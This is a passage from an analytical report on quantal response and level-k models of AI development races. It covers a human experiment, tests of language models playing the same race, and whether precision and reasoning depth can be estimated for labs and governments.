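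Before the race, participants also picked one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. This choice measured how willing they were to take risks.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance. They expected people to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, and they expected willingness to take risks to affect how often people chose Unsafe. The data supported neither. From the second round onwards, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 percent of the time at a risk of 60 percent and 56.4 percent of the time at 90 percent. The gambles they had picked did not predict their choices in the race.

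At 10 percent risk, people chose Unsafe 64.0 percent of the time. The researchers added this group after noticing that many people opened with Unsafe and then responded to their rival. The gap between this group and the others is barely statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and risk preferences. Part of the gap may come from who took part, since about 69 percent of the people in the 10 percent group were South African, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group.

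### How people responded to each other

The rival's last move was the strongest predictor in the main analysis. In a regression that also included a player's own last move and position, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. This pattern resembles the copying strategies more than commitment to one policy for the whole race.

The evidence about race position is weaker, although Fernández Domingos and Han mention falling behind in their title. In their fullest regression, players who were further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe after a round in which both players chose Safe. This result is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it loses significance when the regression leaves out each player's first move. In a version without interactions between the predictors, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose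 Unsafe.

Even the response to rivals depends on the statistical method. The regression that the researchers planned in advance allows each pair its own underlying tendency to be Unsafe. In it, a player's own last move is the strongest predictor, but the effect is the opposite of habit. After a round in which the rival was Safe, the odds of being Unsafe were about half as high for players who had just been Unsafe as for those who had just been Safe. The rival's last move has a smaller effect that narrowly misses statistical significance, so some of the apparent copying may reflect lasting differences between pairs. All the findings about rivals and position come from exploratory analysis, and the researchers describe them as associations, not causes.

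### What λ would match these choices?

To compare the experiment with quantal response, we can treat each participant as if they had committed to Safe or Unsafe for the whole race. Under the logit formula, the λ that matches an observed rate of Safe choices is then the natural logarithm of the odds of Safe divided by the payoff advantage of Safe over Unsafe.

At 10 percent risk, participants chose Safe 36 percent of the time. Against a rival who chooses Safe at that rate, Safe is worth 53.9 points less than Unsafe, so λ is −0.575 / −53.9, or about 0.011. At 60 percent risk, Safe is worth 7.6 points less, and matching the observed rate requires a λ of about 0.031. At 90 percent risk, Safe is worth 19.6 points more than Unsafe, yet participants chose it less than half the time. Only a negative λ (about −0.013) would produce that, which would mean that players prefer worse options.

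The last two columns of the table show the predictions for all three groups at each positive λ. All figures except the observed rates are calculated here from the published payoffs.

| Maximum risk | Observed Unsafe rate | Advantage of Safe (points) | λ needed | Predicted Unsafe rate, λ = 0.011 | Predicted Unsafe rate, λ = 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | −53.9 | 0.011 | 64% | 85% |
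| 60% | 55.8% | −7.6 | 0.031 | 52% | 56% |
| 90% | 56.4% | 19.6 | None | 43% | 26% |

The payoffs are in the same units throughout, so if λ were a stable trait of people like these, one value should roughly fit all three groups. The closest single value is about 0.007, which predicts Unsafe rates of 59, 51 and 46 percent. These predictions are below the observed rate in every group, by 10 percentage points at the highest risk.

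A different formula would not solve the problem, because any rule that makes better options more likely must keep the Unsafe rate below one half at 90 percent risk when rivals are Safe as often as they were here. Adding risk aversion, which improved the fit in matching pennies, would worsen it here, because being Unsafe at 90 percent risk is a gamble with a low chance of success. Chance is an unlikely explanation, though it can't be ruled out. The observed rate is about three standard errors above one half if we treat participants as independent, and fewer if we allow for partners influencing each other.

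### Why rates per round are not strategies

The calculation treats a 56 percent Unsafe rate as if 56 percent of people had chosen Unsafe in every round. But someone who chooses Unsafe in five of nine rounds has followed neither of the two committed strategies. At a maximum risk of 90 percent, that player has a 50 percent chance of a setback after winning, compared with 90 percent for a player who always chooses Unsafe.

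This difference gives people a good reason to choose Unsafe. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent and both companies have been Unsafe in five of nine rounds, and ignore the small payoffs earned along the way. They tie, so each gets 50 points with a 50 percent chance of keeping them, worth 25 on average. If one company had been Unsafe once more, it would have won 100 points with a 40 percent chance of keeping them, worth 40 on average. A player in a close race can therefore gain from another unsafe round even at this level of risk, and the two-strategy calculation wrongly counts that choice as an error.

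Including the two copying strategies makes the model more realistic but barely changes the result. With all four strategies available, the λ needed to match the Unsafe rate from the second round onwards is about 0.012 at 10 percent risk and 0.029 at 60 percent. At 90 percent, there is still no λ that matches the rate, and by this report's calculation, any quantal response rule that makes better strategies more likely keeps the Unsafe rate at or below about 50 percent.

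The failure is therefore evidence against a specific model, in which people choose one of a few simple strategies at the start and a single λ describes all their errors. It doesn't show that people choose without error, or that quantal response would fail if applied to each round separately. A fairer test would apply it this way, using agent quantal response, with the value of each move depending on the player's position, the accumulated risk and the rival's likely next move. No published analysis of this experiment appears to have tried this.

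### The evolutionary fit

Fernández Domingos and Han instead explain their data with their imitation model. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that with strong selection (β = 2) and a 2 percent rate of random experimentation (mutation), the model predicts Unsafe rates of about 99, 98 and 2 percent at the three risk levels. People's actual rates were far less extreme. The best fit needed much weaker selection (β = 0.01) and a 5 percent mutation rate.

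These values suggest noisy play. At β = 0.01, a company has a 55 percent chance of copying a competitor that earns 20 points more. Although 0.01 is close to the 0.011 calculated for the low-risk group, it is not an estimate of λ. Under quantal response, the payoff difference affects each choice once, whereas in an imitating population a small bias builds up as companies repeatedly copy each other. The researchers also fixed the mutation rate at 5 percent before finding the best β, and a different rate could have given a different β.

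The imitation model also does not fit how the experiment was run. Each person played only one race, so nobody could see how other pairs had done and copy the winners. The model can still match the pattern of choices without describing how participants arrived at them.

### Language models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* tested seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in the race. In the two-player races, each model played a copy of itself, and the study compared 60 player records per model with the human data.

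The researchers first tested whether a language model could follow the game by asking Qwen2.5-7B, a small, older model, 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time and always looked up the payoff for a single round correctly. But it worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time, and the expected payoff only 17 percent. A model can thus produce valid moves without keeping track of the race. The researchers did not run this audit on the seven models in the main comparison, so it gives reason for caution about those models' results but does not measure how well they understood the game.

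Over the first five rounds, the Unsafe rate was 56 percent for people, while the models ranged from 17 percent for GPT-5-nano to 83 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human rate, at 54 percent. Both Claude models were below it, at 22 percent for Sonnet 5 and 33 percent for Opus 5.

The researchers published rates at each risk level for five of the models. The number in brackets is the λ that would match each rate in the two-strategy race, calculated here the same way as for people.

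| Players | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64.0% (0.011) | 55.8% (0.031) | 56.4% (none) |
| GPT-5-nano | 12.3% (none) | 15.1% (0.31) | 14.5% (0.045) |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 57.7% (0.006) | 49.6% (none) | 56.7% (none) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% (infinite) | 72.3% (0.074) | 53.9% (none) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% (infinite) | 80.1% (0.090) | 69.9% (none) |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% (0.030) | 70.8% (0.071) | 62.6% (none) |

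No model has a usable λ at all three risk levels. GPT-5-nano shows how misleading λ can be. It played Unsafe in 12 to 15 percent of rounds at every risk level, as if it followed a simple rule of usually playing Safe. But its λ doesn't exist at 10 percent risk, is high at 60 percent and is a seventh of that at 90 percent, because the payoffs changed while its behaviour stayed nearly the same.

Claude Opus 5 was closer to a player who never errs. It chose Unsafe in nearly every decision at 10 percent risk and in almost none at 90 percent.

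People varied far more than any single model did. A clustering algorithm sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns, and all eleven appeared among the human players. Three mostly safe patterns covered 95 percent of GPT-5-nano's records. The researchers trained a simple classifier to guess whether a record came from a person or a particular model. It correctly identified 97 percent of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's records but only 33 percent of people's, because different people played like different models.

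A model can match people's overall Unsafe rate and still respond differently to its rival. GPT-5.4-nano nearly matched that rate, but the rival's last move, which was the best predictor of what people did next, helped little in predicting the model's choices. Claude Sonnet 5 was Unsafe much less often than people, yet the rival's last move predicted its choices about as well as it predicted people's.

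Only two OpenAI models were tested in races with three to five companies. With three, four and five companies, GPT-5-nano played Unsafe 16, 27 and 22 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4-nano did so 84, 87 and 84 percent of the time. Neither rate rose or fell steadily as competitors were added. The payoffs and the length of the instructions also changed with the number of companies, and each combination of model, risk and group size had only ten races.

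### Estimates of λ for language models

Measuring λ, the precision of choices, is harder in a language model because the result can depend on temperature, a setting the operator chooses that controls how randomly the model picks each word. People have no equivalent setting. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a language model had to infer which of two boxes a coloured ball had come from. The fitted λ was effectively infinite at a temperature of 0, 13.25 at 0.5 and 8.93 at 1.0.

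In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) corrected their earlier study, which tried to measure λ for seven models in strategic games. In one game, each model received a number from 1 to 6 and claimed a number at least that high, and its opponent could challenge a suspected bluff. Some models used the entire length limit on hidden reasoning and returned no answer. The software that read the answers then recorded a default move without raising an error.

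This happened in 1,274 of the 1,280 moves recorded for Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and in 1,101 of those recorded for GPT-5-mini. The default in a repeated prisoner's dilemma was to defect, which made Kimi K2 appear to be a skilled strategist, with an estimated λ of 1.10. The revised version withdraws that estimate and the estimates for both models in the bluffing game.

For the five models that gave real answers in the bluffing game, λ ranges from 0.53 to 1.11. These figures are also hard to interpret. They rely on the payoff formula in the first version of the study, and that formula does not match the game the models played. A fixed bluffing rate for each model predicted new choices at least as well as quantal response did. GPT-4o-mini had the highest λ but bluffed least. When the researchers described the same game in plainer terms, GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from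 8 percent to about 65 percent, while Claude Haiku's stayed near 59 percent.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-fitting λ for the remaining models was zero, which would normally mean random choice, but the models cooperated about nine times in ten. Like people at 90 percent risk in the company race, they behaved systematically but didn't follow the payoffs the analysis assumed.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used 500 scenarios for each game and presented 100 of them ten times. The repeats help to estimate precision separately from the lapse rate, which covers occasional trembling-hand errors. Repeating a question is easy with a language model because it starts each time with no memory of its earlier answers, but it would be almost impossible with a company's board.

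### Estimates of depth

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) compared how four language models and people played the same 144 one-shot games, each with two players and two choices. They fitted a model that combines level-k reasoning with noisy choice. The estimated level was near 1 for the people and three of the language models, and 2.07 for the fourth, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-OSS.

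The three models near level 1 responded to payoffs about twice as strongly as people did, so players with similar reasoning depth can differ considerably in precision. Ferraz and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. Two versions of the same Qwen model, one with extra training to follow instructions and one without, made the same choice 96 percent of the time, but the payoff information inside the version with extra training was more closely linked to its final choice. The researchers conclude that a fitted level describes behaviour and does not show that a model reasons through that many steps.

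Other studies also show that the level of reasoning is hard to estimate. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026) cites a study of guessing games that placed reasoning models near level 3 and people below level 2. It also warns that a language model can choose the right action in an ordinary game without reasoning step by step, perhaps because it has seen the answer before. In *CHBench* (2025), which tested older models, giving the models a record of earlier play raised the estimated share of choices above level 0. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) fitted a cognitive hierarchy, but the estimate of average depth reached the edge of the range the researchers had allowed, so the data could not identify it.

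When researchers do find that a model plays at a clear level, that level may stay fixed during a game. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) ran Qwen models of six sizes through the two-thirds guessing game. Each model's guesses clustered around one or two numbers, whereas human guesses are spread over several levels. Raising the temperature widened the spread around a model's usual guess but did not reproduce the human mix of levels. Larger models generally guessed lower, as if they reasoned further, but the largest always guessed about 44, which is shallower than level 1.

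Teo also had the models play a ten-round game in which players contribute to a shared pot. People's contributions fell by about 0.9 tokens a round, while the models' mostly stayed flat or rose. Models that don't adjust as people do would be poor substitutes for them in a race where safety declines as each side reacts to the other.

### What can a stand-in show?

Some researchers use language models in place of human decision-makers because the models are cheap to run and don't get bored. Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, argues that this does not work in strategic games. Across fifteen studies, models tended to be fairer, more cooperative or closer to Nash equilibrium than people. Teo proposes that models retrieve textbook solutions, while people compute their own answers with limited ability. That fits the guessing game, but it doesn't fit a cited study of one-shot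 prisoner's dilemmas, where the textbook solution is to defect but GPT-3.5 cooperated 65 percent of the time, compared with 37 percent for people.

*Humans Are More Diverse* told models to imitate an executive, using six descriptions that ranged from very cautious to very willing to take risks. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised the Unsafe rate by 51 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. But among people, measured willingness to take risks had almost no relation to Unsafe play. A simulated race between a "cautious" and a "bold" chief executive would therefore mostly show how strongly the model responds to those words.

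A model that plays like people in one role may not do so in another. In Foster's matching pennies experiments, all six models responded almost equally to their own prize. When they played the other side of the game and the prize was four times its base level, their choices differed widely. Gemini never chose Left, while Claude Haiku chose it in 19 percent of its replies.

Researchers can still use language models to test the experiment before recruiting hundreds of people, for example to check whether a change of wording reverses the result. Models can also provide counterexamples. GPT-5-nano's nearly constant behaviour shows that an overall Unsafe rate, even one measured over many races, need not reflect any response to risk.

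The results are most informative about language models that make the decisions themselves or advise the people who do, because the model is then no longer a stand-in for people and its own tendencies matter. Using models this way would also weaken quantal response's assumption that rivals err independently, since two laboratories advised by the same model could misjudge a race in the same way at the same time. Opponents may also react to the model. In one experiment that Teo cites, people chose lower numbers in a guessing game against language models than against other people.

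## Can the parameters be estimated for labs and states?

Researchers running an experiment can set the payoffs and recruit more players if the results are unclear, but nobody can do either for the few laboratories and governments competing to develop AI. Economists call a parameter identified if unlimited data would determine its value. In the simplest race models, choices alone identify neither precision (λ) nor depth of reasoning, so observing more decisions would not be enough to estimate them.

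### Why a good fit can mean little

Quantal response can fit almost any behaviour if the modeller is free to choose the errors. Suppose two companies in the dilemma at p = 0.3 are each Safe 90 percent of the time. Safe is then worth 27.7 points less than Unsafe, so the companies usually pick the worse option. Now suppose each company has a private error that adds 30 points to the value of Safe nine times out of ten and subtracts 270 points otherwise. The error averages zero, but it makes each company Safe 90 percent of the time, so this behaviour is a quantal response equilibrium (calculated here).

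Haile and colleagues prove that a modeller can do the same in any finite game, provided every option has some chance of being chosen. Their proof still works if the errors must be independent across options, or if they must have the same distribution for every option. Requiring both, as the logit formula does, rules out some behaviour, including the 90 percent in this example. But in the dilemma, logit can still match any Safe rate between zero and one half exactly with a suitable λ, so matching one such rate is no evidence for the formula.

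Two kinds of restriction make the theory falsifiable: monotonicity, meaning that players choose better options more often than worse ones, and invariance, meaning that the distribution of errors stays the same when payoffs change. Invariance lets an analyst compare games. If players have two options and one gains value relative to the other, given what rivals actually do, they must choose it at least as often as before.

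The invariance assumption allows a constant bias toward one option, which monotonicity rules out. At a risk of 90 percent, people in the race experiment chose Safe less than half the time, although it was the better option according to the two-strategy calculation. A constant taste for speed could explain this, but it could not explain a large fall in the Safe rate as the risk rose. Between 60 and 90 percent risk, the rate fell by less than one percentage point, which could easily be chance.

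Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2018), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned this idea into a statistical test that needs no formula for the errors. The test covers games with more than two options and compares several games at once. For any sequence of games that ends where it began, the analyst takes the change in each option's expected payoff from one game to the next and weights it by how often the player chose that option in the earlier game. Quantal response requires the sum of these weighted changes over the sequence to be zero or negative. Roughly, players must shift towards options that have improved.

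The test was applied to data from 96 students who played card-matching games with three options. With all the students pooled, the test statistic was 68, far above the 30 at which the test rejects quantal response. Applied to each student separately, the test rejected the theory for 29 of the 96 at the 5 percent level. Pooling assumes that everyone's errors have the same distribution, and the students evidently differed. But each student played each game only 10 or 20 times, so passing the individual test is weak evidence for the theory.

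An analyst of AI developers would have to pool data across companies, because no single company makes enough comparable decisions. Pooling also causes trouble when a game has several equilibria, and Melo and colleagues warn that their test may therefore be unsuitable for data from outside laboratory experiments. Suppose many pairs of companies play the coordination race at p = 0.6 with λ = 0.4. Half the pairs have settled into the safe equilibrium, where each company chooses Safe 98 percent of the time, and half into the unsafe one, where companies almost never choose Safe. An analyst who combined their data would see a Safe rate of 49 percent and estimate λ at about 0.007, a sixtieth of its true value (calculated here). The analyst would then wrongly conclude that the companies choose almost at random, although they rarely err.

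### Precision and payoffs come as a product

Even if the logit formula is exactly right, a company's choices reveal only the product of its precision and the payoff gap. Rearranging the formula gives

λD = ln(probability of Safe / probability of Unsafe).

A laboratory that chooses Safe 80 percent of the time has a λD of 1.39. Its λ is 1.39 per billion pounds if Safe is worth £1 billion more to it than Unsafe, and 0.139 if Safe is worth £10 billion more. An analyst who doesn't know what the laboratory values therefore can't tell a precise laboratory with a slight preference for Safe from an erratic one with a strong preference.

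Suppose a new contract makes Unsafe worth £2 billion more to each of the two laboratories. The precise laboratory's probability of choosing Safe falls from 80 to 20 percent, while the erratic one's falls only from 80 to 75 percent.

A payoff change of known size can separate λ from the unknown payoffs. Suppose a government offers £1 billion for choosing Safe, and a laboratory's Safe rate rises from 50 to 60 percent while its rival's behaviour stays the same. The log odds of Safe rise by 0.41, so λ is 0.41 per £1 billion, whatever else the laboratory cares about. This calculation assumes that the payment does not change the distribution of errors and that the laboratory values an extra billion equally in both situations. If the rival reacts to the payment, the analyst must also know how much that reaction is worth to the laboratory, which is another unknown payoff.

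### When depth leaves no trace

A different obstacle to estimating depth of reasoning is that players at different levels may make the same choice. In the coordination race with a common level-0, levels 1, 2 and 3 all choose the same action, so an analyst could observe a thousand races without learning how many companies were at each of these levels. The dilemma has the same problem, and chicken separates only odd levels from even ones. In general, an analyst can recognise a level only if it has its own action, so a game with two options can separate at most two levels.

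*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* makes this condition precise and shows that a published negotiation test fails it. In the test, two players each claim part of a pool of items and get nothing if their claims overlap. Suppose there are ten identical items and a level-0 player claims six. A level-1 player claims the remaining four, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of four, claims six, the same as the level-0 player.

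The paper also presents a game that does separate levels. Five players sit in a ring, and each picks a number up to 20. A player gets a bonus of 10 for choosing exactly 3 less than the neighbour on one side, and a bonus of 3 for choosing exactly 7 more than the neighbour on the other. If level-0 players choose 20, levels 1 to 9 choose 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Each level from 0 to 9 therefore has its own number, and the sequence returns to 20 only at level 10. Officials could play this game, but they might reason at a different level in an AI race, since people's depth of reasoning varies with the structure of the game and the incentives.

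Among AI race models, Armstrong and colleagues' race comes closest to meeting the condition, because each further step of reasoning leads to a different safety level. But inferring the number of steps from a safety level requires knowing both the starting point and the enmity between the teams. A safety level of about 0.1 could come from a team that reasons three steps from a rival with no precautions, or about twelve steps from a fully safe rival. A level of 0.85 is one step from full safety when enmity is 1, but between four and five steps when enmity is 0.2 (calculated here).

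Shallow reasoning can also be mistaken for noise. In the dilemma at p = 0.3, cognitive hierarchy with an average level of τ = 1.5 and a random level-0 predicts that 11 percent of companies choose Safe, while logit at λ = 0.05 predicts 12 percent. One observed rate can't distinguish the two theories, but observing choices at different levels of risk can, because as p goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the cognitive hierarchy prediction stays at 11 percent and the logit prediction rises from 6 to 25 percent (calculated here).

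The two theories are closely related. Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer show in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* that cognitive hierarchy is a special case of a quantal response model in which players differ in precision and underestimate how precise others are. Evans and Prokopenko's model has separate parameters for choice errors and limited depth of reasoning. They fitted both to laboratory games, and the fitted values also predicted held-out data. A single Safe rate from an AI race would not be enough to estimate both parameters.

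### Telephone companies and electricity generators

Economists have estimated depth of reasoning for real companies in at least two industries. *Who Thinks about the Competition?* (Goldfarb and Xiao, 2011) studies new entrants to American local telephone markets, which a 1996 law had opened to competition. Each company had to decide which cities to enter before it could see what most of the others would do.

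The data covered 234 medium-sized cities and 96 companies. Companies needed a state licence before they could operate, so Goldfarb and Xiao knew which ones could have entered a city but stayed out. The average city had 25 licensed companies, of which 2 entered. In their model, a level-0 company ignores its rivals and readily enters an attractive city. A level-1 company expects a crowd of level-0 entrants and tends to stay away, and higher levels fall in between. Companies facing the same city therefore behave very differently if many are at level 0 or 1, and more alike if most are at higher levels. This difference in spread lets the model separate depth of reasoning from dislike of competition.

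The estimated average level was 2.59 in 1998, which implies that about 27 percent of companies were at level 0 or 1. Companies whose chief executives had more experience, or a degree in economics or business, tended to have higher levels. Higher-level companies were also more likely to survive until 2002, although the estimates were made without data on survival. By then, the average level had risen to 4.35, but that figure is harder to interpret because companies could see where their rivals had already gone.

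Goldfarb and Xiao's study assumes that a manager's experience and education affect profit only through better guesses about the competition. They call this a strong assumption but offer some support for it. Among companies that had entered, these characteristics did not predict survival once Goldfarb and Xiao accounted for the market and the number of competitors. The model estimates depth of reasoning but not precision per dollar, because it fixes the spread of the random part of profit at one and measures a competitor's effect relative to that noise.

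Prices are also hard to interpret without separate data on costs, because a high offer might mean that a plant is expensive to run or that its owner has misjudged the competition. *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019) solved this problem with unusually good data on auctions in which Texas electricity generators offered to raise or lower their output at short notice. The researchers calculated costs from each plant's fuel use, local fuel prices and the price of pollution permits, then worked out which offer would have earned the most against rivals' actual offers.

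Across 99 auctions, some large companies came close to that best offer, while smaller ones often asked too much for too little electricity. One small company had nearly 400 megawatts available and offered only 35. Good offers would have earned companies between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year more than staying out of the auctions, but only Reliant, a large company, earned more than half of its potential gain.

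These companies had made offers every hour for a year before the study period, and those that offered too little in its first year did much the same in its second. This is some evidence against the view that high stakes and practice soon bring organisations to Nash equilibrium. Hortaçsu and colleagues found that company size was the strongest predictor of strategic depth and that managers' education was a weaker one. When a nuclear plant shut down for two months, their cognitive hierarchy model predicted profits better than a model in which every company made its best offer.

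Hortaçsu and Puller conclude in an earlier study of the same market that the scale of payoffs affects companies' willingness and ability to take part in complex strategic markets. This suggests that the largest AI developers should be closer to Nash equilibrium than a small generator. But the large generators also had a narrow task that they could repeat thousands of times, with a measurable result.

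Political scientists have used quantal response to study states. Haile and colleagues list Curtis Signorino's 1999 work on international conflict among its empirical applications. Past crises provide more cases than AI races do, but analysts have no data like fuel prices from which to calculate what a government would lose by backing down. They have to infer such payoffs from characteristics like military strength, and can estimate them only relative to the noise. Analysts could use such a model to estimate whether stronger states are more likely to resist a threat, but not to obtain a value of λ that applies to other kinds of decisions.

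Data on AI developers include neither the thousands of comparable decisions in the telephone study nor the measured payoffs in the electricity study. A few companies make a few large decisions, each with different technology and rivals, and much of what they stand to gain or lose has no market price.

### What data could an AI race provide?

Release dates are public and numerous, but a company may release a model late because of safety tests, a shortage of chips or disappointing performance, and only delay for safety tests reflects a choice of Safe. A company could also race in private while releasing products slowly. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh distinguish the capabilities a company has deployed from those it holds internally, which may be more advanced. Release dates might still show whether developers hurry after a rival's launch, if the analyst can rule out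 a common cause such as a new generation of chips.

Safety commitments are closer to the choice in the models, since a company either keeps a promise or drops it. But companies choose their own promises. If they commit only to precautions they already intend to take, a high rate of kept promises reflects which promises they make more than how reliably they choose. A dropped commitment is more informative, particularly if the company gives a rival's conduct as the reason, but the analyst would still need to know what the company would have lost by keeping it.

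Public statements by company leaders may help determine which game the companies are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. *Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, quotes his answer as "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that outcome but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In September 2026, Amodei called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. Sam Altman, Hassabis and Elon Musk soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter urging the US government to back an international effort to develop the necessary tools.

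These statements suggest a coordination race, in which Safe is the best reply to Safe, but a company in the dilemma could also honestly say that it would prefer a pause by everyone. At p = 0.3, mutual Safe is worth 59 to it and mutual Unsafe 47.6, yet it would still choose Unsafe if its rival paused. The question to Hassabis comes closer to distinguishing the two games, because he was asked what he would do if he were certain that the others would pause. But the question was about advocating a pause, which is easier than carrying one out.

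Leaders also have a reason to sound cooperative in either game. At p = 0.3, a company that intends to be Unsafe earns 85.1 if its rival is Safe and 47.6 if its rival is Unsafe, so it gains from any statement that persuades the rival to slow down. The statements therefore provide modest evidence about how leaders rank the outcomes and almost none about λ. They may be more useful for level-k models, where level-0 could be defined as a company that does what its leader has announced.

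War games, in which experts or officials act out a crisis, can reveal options that a modeller left out and what each side expects of the other at the start. Recordings of team discussions would be especially useful, because they can show what players expect a non-strategic rival to do, as messages between teammates did in the guessing game. But war games are a weak source of estimates, because their designers choose the scenario, each game involves only a few teams, and the players do not bear the consequences of a catastrophe or a lost market.

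Paid experiments with officials or executives would solve the problem of unknown payoffs and replace guesses based on students. The second benefit matters if managers' experience and education affect their depth of reasoning, as they seemed to in the telephone markets. Camerer and colleagues' group of 20 chief executives is a small start. But such experiments can't ensure that the estimates carry over to a real race. Haile and colleagues note that researchers usually estimate a new λ for each version of a game, and that the best value often shifts as players gain experience. If λ differs between two laboratory games, there is little reason to expect it to be the same in a government's decision about AI.

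Applying estimates from individuals to groups adds another uncertainty, because a majority vote corrects independent errors but not a shared mistake. At a payoff gap of 1, three officials who each have a λ of 1.39 would have an effective λ of 2.15 as a group if they err independently, but still 1.39 if they all rely on the same mistaken briefing. Experiments on individuals can't show which case applies, so it would be better to test groups that share information and argue as a real committee does. The telephone and electricity studies are some of the best evidence, because whole organisations made the decisions with their own money at stake.

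A government could produce better data than any of these sources by changing a known payoff for some developers and not others. For example, it could offer some developers a fixed payment for undergoing an outside safety test. Comparing the two groups' behavior before and after the change would help isolate the payment's effect. The result would apply most directly to decisions about testing, and less clearly to a decision about whether to pause.

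### What 20 decisions would reveal

Suppose that all these problems disappeared. An analyst observes 20 independent decisions, knows that Safe was worth exactly 1 unit more than Unsafe each time, and sees developers choose Safe in 16 of them. The estimate of λ is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Its standard error is

1 / √(20 × 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.56,

which gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.29 to 2.48.

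The interval is too wide for most forecasts. If the stakes rose so that Safe was worth 3 units more, the chance of a developer wrongly choosing Unsafe would be 29 percent at the lower end and about 1 in 1,700 at the upper end. To estimate λ to within 10 percent, the analyst would need about 1,250 such decisions.

Less ideal data would widen the interval further. If the payoff gap could be anywhere from 0.5 to 2, the interval for λ would run from about 0.15 to 5. If four laboratories each made five of the 20 decisions, and decisions within a laboratory had a correlation of 0.5, the 20 decisions would be as informative as about seven independent ones. The interval would then run from −0.5 to 3.3, so the analyst could not rule out random choice.

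Even if developers chose Safe all 20 times, we could conclude with 95 percent confidence only that λ was above 1.8, although the best estimate would be infinite.

The same number of decisions would also be too few to show whether a safe equilibrium exists in the company race. At p = 0.6, mutual Safe can last if λ is 0.4 but breaks down if it is 0.2. Suppose an analyst could watch both companies make 20 other decisions in which one option was worth 10 points more. They would choose the worse option about 12 percent of the time at λ = 0.2 and 2 percent of the time at λ = 0.4. The probability of exactly one such error in 20 decisions is 21 percent at λ = 0.2 and 25 percent at λ = 0.4, so that result would barely help the analyst tell the two values apart. All the figures in this example are this report's own calculations.

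### Reporting ranges instead of estimates

A modeller who can't estimate the parameters can still report which conclusions hold for every plausible value. The table does this for the company race with two committed strategies. λ ranges from 0.01, where a company picks an option worth 10 points more than the alternative 52 percent of the time, to 0.5, where it does so 99 percent of the time. In the last column, level-0 companies can choose Safe with any probability. The figures are this report's own calculations from Fernández Domingos and Han's payoffs.

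| Maximum risk p | How often each company is Safe in any logit equilibrium | What companies at level 1 and above choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 to 41% | Unsafe |
| 0.6 | 0 to 99% | Safe or Unsafe, depending on level-0 |
| 0.85 | 55 to 100% | Safe, unless level-0 is Safe less than 11% of the time |
| 0.95 | 58 to 100% | Safe |

At p = 0.6, the model gives no clear forecast. At p = 0.85, nearly every version of the model favours Safe, though the two theories differ on how reliably players choose it. The logit formula depends only on the product of λ and the payoffs, so the range for λ also covers errors in the overall scale of the payoffs, but not errors in their proportions, such as the value of the prize relative to the cost of precautions.

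Ranges can also show which estimates would be useful. Suppose a regulator uses liability to raise p and wants Safe to be more likely than Unsafe in every logit equilibrium. If companies might be arbitrarily precise, p must be above 0.921. If the regulator knew that λ was at most 1, a p above 0.850 would be enough, and if λ was at most 0.1, a p above 0.660 would be enough. The regulator needs only an upper limit on λ, because companies can stay stuck in mutual Unsafe when they are very precise. A lower limit matters instead for judging whether an existing safe equilibrium at p = 0.6 can last, which requires a λ of at least 0.306 for both companies if they are equally precise.

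Knowledge of level-0 is similarly useful. If the regulator could be sure that other companies expect a non-strategic rival to choose Safe at least a quarter of the time, p would need to exceed only 0.769 for every higher level to choose Safe. Surveys and war games are better suited to measuring these expectations than to estimating λ.

Yi and Wei work out how a public body should act when it competes with a company whose level of reasoning it may not know. If it knows the level, it reasons one step further than the company. If it knows only how likely each level is, it picks the action with the best average result, and if it knows nothing, it picks the action whose worst result is least bad. The regulator who raises p above 0.921 follows this last rule. The rule is safe but can be expensive, because a single unlikely combination of assumptions may determine the policy. Even rough evidence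 that some values of λ are improbable could justify a cheaper policy.

Fudenberg and Koh's zones of trust serve the same purpose, because a reader who doubts a number can check whether changing it would move the race into another zone.

Testing a range of λ values and level-0 assumptions can still give false confidence if the modeller has left out an important strategy. For example, the equilibrium behind the table's upper figure of 99 percent Safe at p = 0.6 disappears once companies can also copy each other's moves. The modeller should therefore repeat the calculation with different lists of strategies as well as different values of λ.
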